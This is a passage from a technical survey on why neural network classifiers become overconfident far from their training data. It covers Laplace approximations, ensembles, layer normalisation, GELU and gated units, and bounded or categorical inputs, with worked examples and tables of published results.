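| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

Temperature scaling left the confidence on scaled noise between 95.9% and 100%. The Laplace approximation gave far lower confidence, which fits the formula if the noise in the weights dominates. By the probit formula, a mean confidence of 50.6% corresponds to a standard deviation of w · u more than 60 times the size of its mean. The drawback is that confidence on test images also fell, by 19 to 28 percentage points.

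With all ten or a hundred classes and noise scaled by 2,000, a single network had a mean confidence of at least 98.7% on every dataset. The last-layer Gaussian lowered it to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, 27.5% on SVHN and 5.9% on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST it stayed at 99.9%, which is still strictly below 1. The suggested reason is that the covariance eigenvalues were too small on MNIST, so the ratio in the formula remained large. A Gaussian over all layers reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but left CIFAR-10 at 61.8%, compared with 17.4% for the last-layer version.

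### Mixtures of Gaussians

A Gaussian around one trained network describes the uncertainty near one solution, whereas an ensemble samples several solutions but leaves out the uncertainty near each. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) combines the two by training several networks independently, fitting a last-layer Gaussian to each, and averaging their predictions with fixed weights that sum to 1. Its theoretical appendix extends the far-from-data analysis to several classes and then to mixtures.

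In the closed-form approximation for K classes, every mean logit and its standard deviation grow in proportion to α within each component, so the inputs to the softmax tend to finite numbers and no class reaches probability 1. The weighted average of the components' probabilities therefore also stays below 1.

For the exact average, the limit is the weighted mean of the components' class shares. Suppose five equally weighted networks each have a mean slope difference of two standard deviations. If all five favour class 1, the mixture's limiting confidence is 0.977, compared with 1 without the Gaussians. If they split three to two, it is 0.595 instead of 0.6. The Gaussians therefore lower confidence mainly when the networks agree. Lowering it further in that case would require more noise in each component, which would also worsen predictions near the data.

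Eschenhagen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their mean confidence on familiar test images and on three kinds of unfamiliar ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN (scene photographs) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.2 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1 | 60.5 | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 93.8 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 61.2 |

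The mixture was the least confident on every unfamiliar dataset and lost only 3.4 points on the familiar one. These results are evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty add up at the distances at which image classifiers are used, but they do not test the limit, because none of the images is scaled.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to this combination in a larger comparison, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks for each of their models on image, text and molecular data, and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 with and without a posterior around each member. Besides last-layer Laplace, they tried a refined, non-Gaussian version of it, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of the weights late in training. They scored predictions by the average log-probability given to the correct answer.

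Jordahn and colleagues found that adding a posterior nearly always helped a single network. This advantage disappeared as ensembles grew, and at 20 members the plain ensembles beat almost all the versions with posteriors on data like the training data. The average rank of the plain networks across datasets (1 is the best of five) improved from 4.6 with one member to 2.2 with twenty, while that of last-layer Laplace worsened from 3.1 to 3.4. Posteriors gave slightly better results on unfamiliar data, but often made results on familiar data worse.

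Part of the explanation may be the underconfidence that Rahaman and Thiery found in averaged predictions. A large ensemble already spreads its probabilities on familiar inputs, and adding noise to each member spreads them more. But only the added noise prevents certainty on a ray where all 20 members agree, so the better choice depends on whether such inputs can occur.

### Why the limit is not 1/K

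As with dropout, the mean and standard deviation of w · h both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio approaches a constant as α increases. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the finite number of ReLU features, because with finitely many the variance of the logits can grow only like α². The confidence then tends to 1/K only if the limiting ratio is zero. For it to tend to 1/K on every ray, the variance has to grow faster than α².

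They get faster growth from infinitely many ReLU units. Place units ReLU(x − c) at every position c from 0 upwards and give each a small independent random weight. At a point x > 0, the units with c below x are active, and the variance of their sum is

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where σ² sets the overall size of the weights. The variance is cubic because the number of active units increases with distance. With units only up to some largest position, the growth beyond it would be quadratic again. Kristiadi and colleagues add mirror-image units for negative x, average over the input features, and add an independent random function of this kind to each logit. Since the function has mean zero, the mean logits do not change. Its variance is nearly zero close to the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie, so it has little effect on them.

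Their Theorem 4 proves that, under the linear approximation of the network and the closed-form approximation for K classes, the confidence then tends to 1/K for every nonzero x. The exact average has the same limit. For large α, the added function is of order α^1.5 and dominates the mean logits and the original noise, which are of order α. Which class has the largest logit then depends only on K independent and identically distributed values, so each class is equally likely to have it.

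Convergence to the limit can be slow. If the logit difference has mean 2α and standard deviation α along a ray, adding a variance of 0.01α³ makes the share of samples that favour class 1 equal to Φ(2/√(1 + 0.01α)). This share is 0.92 at α = 100, 0.58 at α = 10,000 and 0.51 at α = 1,000,000. A larger coefficient would speed up convergence but disturb predictions closer to the data.

To make the method useful at ordinary distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the random function to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the training data even if its pixels do not. They choose the function's scale using either the likelihood of held-out data alone or that likelihood together with noise images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

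| Trained on | One network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | With the added function, tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 24.2 |
| SVHN | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 63.0 |

On uniform noise, one of the unfamiliar sets for MNIST, a single network had a mean confidence of 100.0% and the deep ensemble had 99.9%, so the ensemble's members must have agreed on almost every noise image. The last-layer Gaussian had 95.7%, and the version with the added function had 15.1%.

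Tuning on noise made the model worse calibrated on familiar images. Compared with the last-layer Gaussian alone, the calibration error rose from 2.8% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. Tuning on held-out likelihood limited these errors to 3.6% and 5.7% but helped less on unfamiliar images. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single scale for each layer cannot give outliers high variance while keeping variance low for nearby training data.

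When they scaled up the test images, the model with the added function reached uniform confidence, but the last-layer Gaussian did not, most visibly on MNIST. In another test, they scaled uniform noise by 2,000 and combined the function with other Bayesian methods, averaging ten samples each time. On SVHN, adding the function lowered the confidence of a Gaussian over all layers from 63.4% to 27.5% and that of SWAG from 50.2% to 27.5%. The ideal for ten classes is 10%, but if each of the ten samples is certain of a random class, the most popular class gets 27.5% of the votes on average, so these two results may already be as low as ten samples allow.

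The comparison of growth rates also applies to a single network with no distribution over its weights. Rashid and colleagues proposed adding an extra class whose logit outgrows the others far from the data. For example, if the logits are 2α, α and 0 and the extra logit is 0.1α², the extra class lowers the confidence in class 1 only from 0.665 to 0.605 at α = 1. It overtakes class 1 at α = 20 and beyond that receives almost all the probability, which a user can read as "none of these". Dividing that probability equally among the K original classes gives a nearly uniform prediction instead. At α = 10, however, the network still gives class 1 a probability of 0.9999, so the choice of extra logit determines how far the overconfidence extends.

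## Networks and inputs outside the limit argument

The limits for ensembles and dropout depend on one logit in each member outgrowing all the others along a ray that never ends. Some network designs keep the logits bounded, and many kinds of input cannot grow indefinitely.

The table sorts common designs by what their logits do at large α. A limit of 1 still requires one class to grow fastest.

| Design | Logits at large α | Limiting confidence of one member |
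|---|---|---|
| ReLU units with convolutions, skip connections, pooling or batch normalisation | Straight lines | 1 |
| GELU or SiLU units (smooth versions of the ReLU) | Close to straight lines | 1 |
| Gated units that multiply two growing values | Grow like α² or faster | 1 |
| A layer of sigmoid or tanh units that no skip connection bypasses | Tend to constants | Below 1 |
| Layer normalisation that no skip connection bypasses | Tend to constants | Below 1 |
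| Layer normalisation only inside residual blocks | Close to straight lines | 1 |
| The same, with a final normalisation before the last layer | Tend to constants | Below 1 |

Batch normalisation belongs in the first row only after training, when it uses a fixed mean and spread. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch. Switching the whole network to training mode to turn dropout back on therefore changes the batch normalisation too, and the mask-mass limit no longer applies.

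### Layer normalisation stops the growth

Layer normalisation works on one input at a time. It takes the d values in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(h) = (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

A learned scale and shift for each value usually follow. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

Multiplying h by a positive constant does not change LN(h). If the values entering the normalisation are αu + c, then

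LN(αu + c) = LN(u + c/α) → LN(u)

as α grows. (If all entries of u are equal, subtracting the mean removes αu, and the output is LN(c) at every α.) All later activations and logits are continuous functions of these values, so they converge as well. A softmax of finite logits is always below 1.

In the small network from the earlier examples, the hidden values on the ray through (1, 2) are 3α − 1, α and 0. The table shows the effect of normalising them before the last layer copies them.

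| α | Confidence without normalisation | Confidence with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.758 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.767 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.774 |

The limit can still be high. It rises from 0.774 to 0.9997 if the last-layer weights are five times as large. A normalised vector of d hidden values has length √d before the learned scale and shift. If the last layer comes next, two logits can differ by at most √d times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, plus the bias difference. With 768 hidden values and a weight difference of length 0.5, that allows a gap of 13.9, or a two-class confidence of 0.999999.

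Averaged probabilities tend to the mean of the members' limiting probabilities, and averaged logits tend to the mean of their limiting logits. If three members are copies of the normalised network and two are copies with classes 1 and 2 exchanged, both methods give a limiting confidence of 0.527. With last-layer weights five times as large, probability averaging gives 0.600, which is practically the vote share, and logit averaging gives 0.832. If all five members favour the same class, neither method lowers the limiting confidence below that of one member. With a Gaussian posterior over the last layer, the features also converge, so both the mean and the noise of the logits stop growing.

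A normalised network can also imitate an unnormalised one over a range of inputs that depends on its weights. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and insert RMSNorm after the activation. With one extra hidden unit, the normalised network can approximate the original as closely as desired on any bounded set of inputs, while layer normalisation needs two extra units. In the RMSNorm case, the extra unit outputs a large constant M. After the last-layer weights are rescaled, the other hidden values z are multiplied by 1/√(1 + ‖z‖²/M²), which is close to 1 while ‖z‖ is well below M. With M = 100, the small network still reaches a confidence of 0.999 at α = 4, and its limiting confidence is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ below 1. By the theorem, suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

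### A bound for very wide networks

The argument along a ray gives a separate limit for each direction, but no single bound for all inputs. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove such a bound for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on the squared error. The bound applies to the mean output over random initial weights. This mean depends on the training data only through the neural tangent kernel Θ and the targets.

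Without layer normalisation, Θ(x, x) grows without limit as x gets longer, and some training sets make the mean output unbounded (Theorem 3.1). With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) becomes a ratio of two functions that grow at the same rate, so it never exceeds some constant C (Theorem 3.2). The mean output is therefore bounded for every training set (Theorem 3.3).

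The bound printed in Theorem 3.3 grows with the square root of the largest target. That cannot be right, because doubling every target doubles the mean output. The standard inequality for kernel methods gives

|mean output at x| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn / λ_min)

for n training examples with targets y, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. The theorem assumes that λ_min is positive. The correction changes the size of the bound but not the conclusion that one exists.

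The main theorems cover ReLU and leaky ReLU units. An appendix extends the bound to GELU and SiLU units, and to other architectures in which layer normalisation directly follows the first linear layer. These results do not directly cover softmax classifiers trained on the cross-entropy loss. A bounded mean also gives little information about how far individual members spread around it.

Proposition 3.4 shows that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that minimise the training loss and still produce arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. The bound therefore depends on which loss-minimising weights gradient descent reaches from a random start.

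Ziomek and colleagues first fitted networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training range, networks without layer normalisation continued along a straight line, while those with it soon levelled off, wherever the normalisation was placed. Levelling off is wrong for the straight-line target, and they do not claim that normalisation solves extrapolation.

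In one test, models were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, from a set of 45,730, and then used to predict a structural error measure for larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the same network without it and 27% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method. On held-out smaller proteins, all the methods explained between 58% and 61%. In another test, the task was to predict age from photographs of people in an ethnic category absent from the training data, and every network with layer normalisation again did better than the one without. Both are regression tasks, so the results support the claim about bounded outputs but include no confidence figures.

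*Exactness at Inference* summarises experiments on classifiers by Kang and colleagues. Across eight datasets with shifted test data, convolutional networks and transformers drifted towards a constant prediction as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the one that minimises the training loss, which under cross-entropy is the vector of class frequencies. With K balanced classes, each frequency would be 1/K, the ideal value. *Exactness at Inference* attributes the drift partly to normalisation layers and partly to high-dimensional inputs. But the ray argument does not imply that a normalised network's limiting logits are equal, so a normalised classifier may also settle at a high confidence.

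### Skip connections around the normalisation

Many modern networks, including most transformers, put the normalisation inside a residual block, which computes h + F(LN(h)). The term F(LN(h)) stays bounded, but the skip connection carries h forward unchanged, so if h grows like αu, the block's output does too. In a different setting, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that every output of a layer normalisation is at most √(d − 1) in size before the learned scale and shift, at any depth, but this bound likewise does not cover the values between normalisations.

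If the last layer takes h directly as input, the logits have slopes again and the confidence of a single network tends to 1. A final normalisation before the last layer prevents this. But when only the skip path grows, the input to that normalisation is αu plus a bounded remainder, so its output tends to LN(u). The contribution of every residual block then vanishes in the limit, however many blocks there are, and the prediction depends only on the first linear layer, the final normalisation and the last layer.

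Normalising directly after the first linear layer works differently. The skip connections then carry only bounded values, so the blocks still affect the limit.

### GELU and gated units

The GELU, a common replacement for the ReLU, is the function tΦ(t), with Φ as before. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. For the limits along a ray, they do. Dividing a GELU by the scale of its input gives

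GELU(αt) / α = tΦ(αt) → max(0, t)

Applying this layer by layer shows that each logit divided by α tends to the corresponding logit of a ReLU network with the same weights and no biases. These bias-free logits are the slopes, so wherever one is larger than all the others, the limits for single networks and for both kinds of averaging follow as before.

Biases hardly complicate the argument. GELU(t) and ReLU(t) differ by |t|Φ(−|t|), which is never more than 0.17. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) bounds this difference by the normal density at t, so it quickly approaches zero as |t| grows. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) proves a similar rescaling result for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation with linear tails, such as SiLU.

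A GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but a network usually contains units facing both ways, so its output can grow in both directions. *Exactness at Inference* trained a network with 64 GELU units on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, its output had slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output became constant on the left. A classifier with such a region would have a fixed confidence there, as a ReLU network does when a whole hidden layer is off.

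Gated units multiply two linear functions of the previous layer after applying an activation to one of them. In the original gated linear unit, the activation is a sigmoid. Along a ray, the sigmoid tends to 0 or 1 unless its input stays constant, so the product still approaches a straight line. SwiGLU, which many large language models use, applies a SiLU instead, so both factors can grow and their product then grows like α². Stacking such layers without normalisation gives higher powers of α.

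The class whose logit has the largest leading term then dominates, usually at a smaller α than with linear growth. With two classes and a logit difference of 0.1α, the confidence reaches 0.999 at α = 69. Adding 0.05α² to the difference lowers this to α = 10.8. However, language models commonly combine SwiGLU with RMSNorm, including a final RMSNorm that keeps their logits bounded.

### Pixels and other bounded inputs

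If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 can be scaled by at most α = 2. By the saturation formula, a ten-class ReLU network without biases is guaranteed to reach a confidence of 0.999 once α times the slope gap is 9.1, which at α = 2 requires a gap of about 4.6. With a gap of 0.1, the confidence at α = 2 is at most 0.55, so no valid scaling of that image brings the confidence near its limit of 1.

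Bounded inputs can still produce overconfidence. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images to reach 99.9% confidence, clipped every value above 1 back to 1, and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%.

| Training data | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Clipping takes an image off the ray, so the theorem does not explain these results. At a scale of 8.1, the median for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, clipping sets about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image to exactly 1. The high confidence on the resulting nearly white images is a property of these trained networks.

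Overconfidence is also easier to reduce on a bounded domain, because training noise can cover it in a way that is impossible on an unbounded one. ACET trains on noise from the same box that contains every valid image. The highest confidence Hein and colleagues could find near noise images averaged 1.000 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.112 for the network trained with ACET.

### Sensor readings and clinical measurements

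Software often enforces no upper limit on measurements in a table, so one wrong unit can move an input very far. Laboratories report creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in two units, and 1 milligram per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre. Suppose a model expects milligrams per decilitre and standardises the feature using a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A normal value of 88.4 micromoles per litre, entered without conversion, then appears to be about 175 standard deviations above the mean.

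With two classes and no biases, a single ReLU network with a slope gap of 0.05 per standard deviation has a logit difference of 8.7 at that point and is 99.98% confident. With a gap of 0.01, it is 85% confident. So for an input with one data-entry error, the limit describes some networks well and others only roughly.

Ulmer and Cinà chose to scale one feature partly because patient populations and hospital protocols change over time. These gradual changes move inputs much less than a unit error does, so the limit describes them less well. Clipping each feature to its training range prevents inputs from moving arbitrarily far along a ray. But it also turns the creatinine error into a plausible extreme value, which hides the error unless the software records the clipping.

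### Categories, counts and tokens

Ulmer and Cinà note that limit arguments do not apply to categorical or ordinal features, and suggest comparing the training and test distributions directly instead. Blood type cannot be increased, and a pain score from 0 to 10 stops at 10. A category absent from training can still cause problems. If each category has its own 0-or-1 input, training without weight decay leaves the weights on the unused input at their random initial values. The new category then shifts each member's logits by a different random amount, but the shift has a fixed size. Limit arguments do apply to counts, such as the number of earlier hospital visits, because counts have no maximum and a logit that follows a straight line has the same limit along the whole numbers.

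A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a stored vector for each one. Tokens cannot be scaled, so text gives no ray to follow. With V tokens in the vocabulary there are Vⁿ sequences of length n, and the highest confidence over all of them is below 1 if the logits are finite and the arithmetic is exact, though it may be extremely close to 1. A researcher could scale the stored vectors, but no text would produce those inputs. Sensor values and image patches can be scaled, so a transformer that reads them does have a ray, and its limit depends on where its normalisation layers are.
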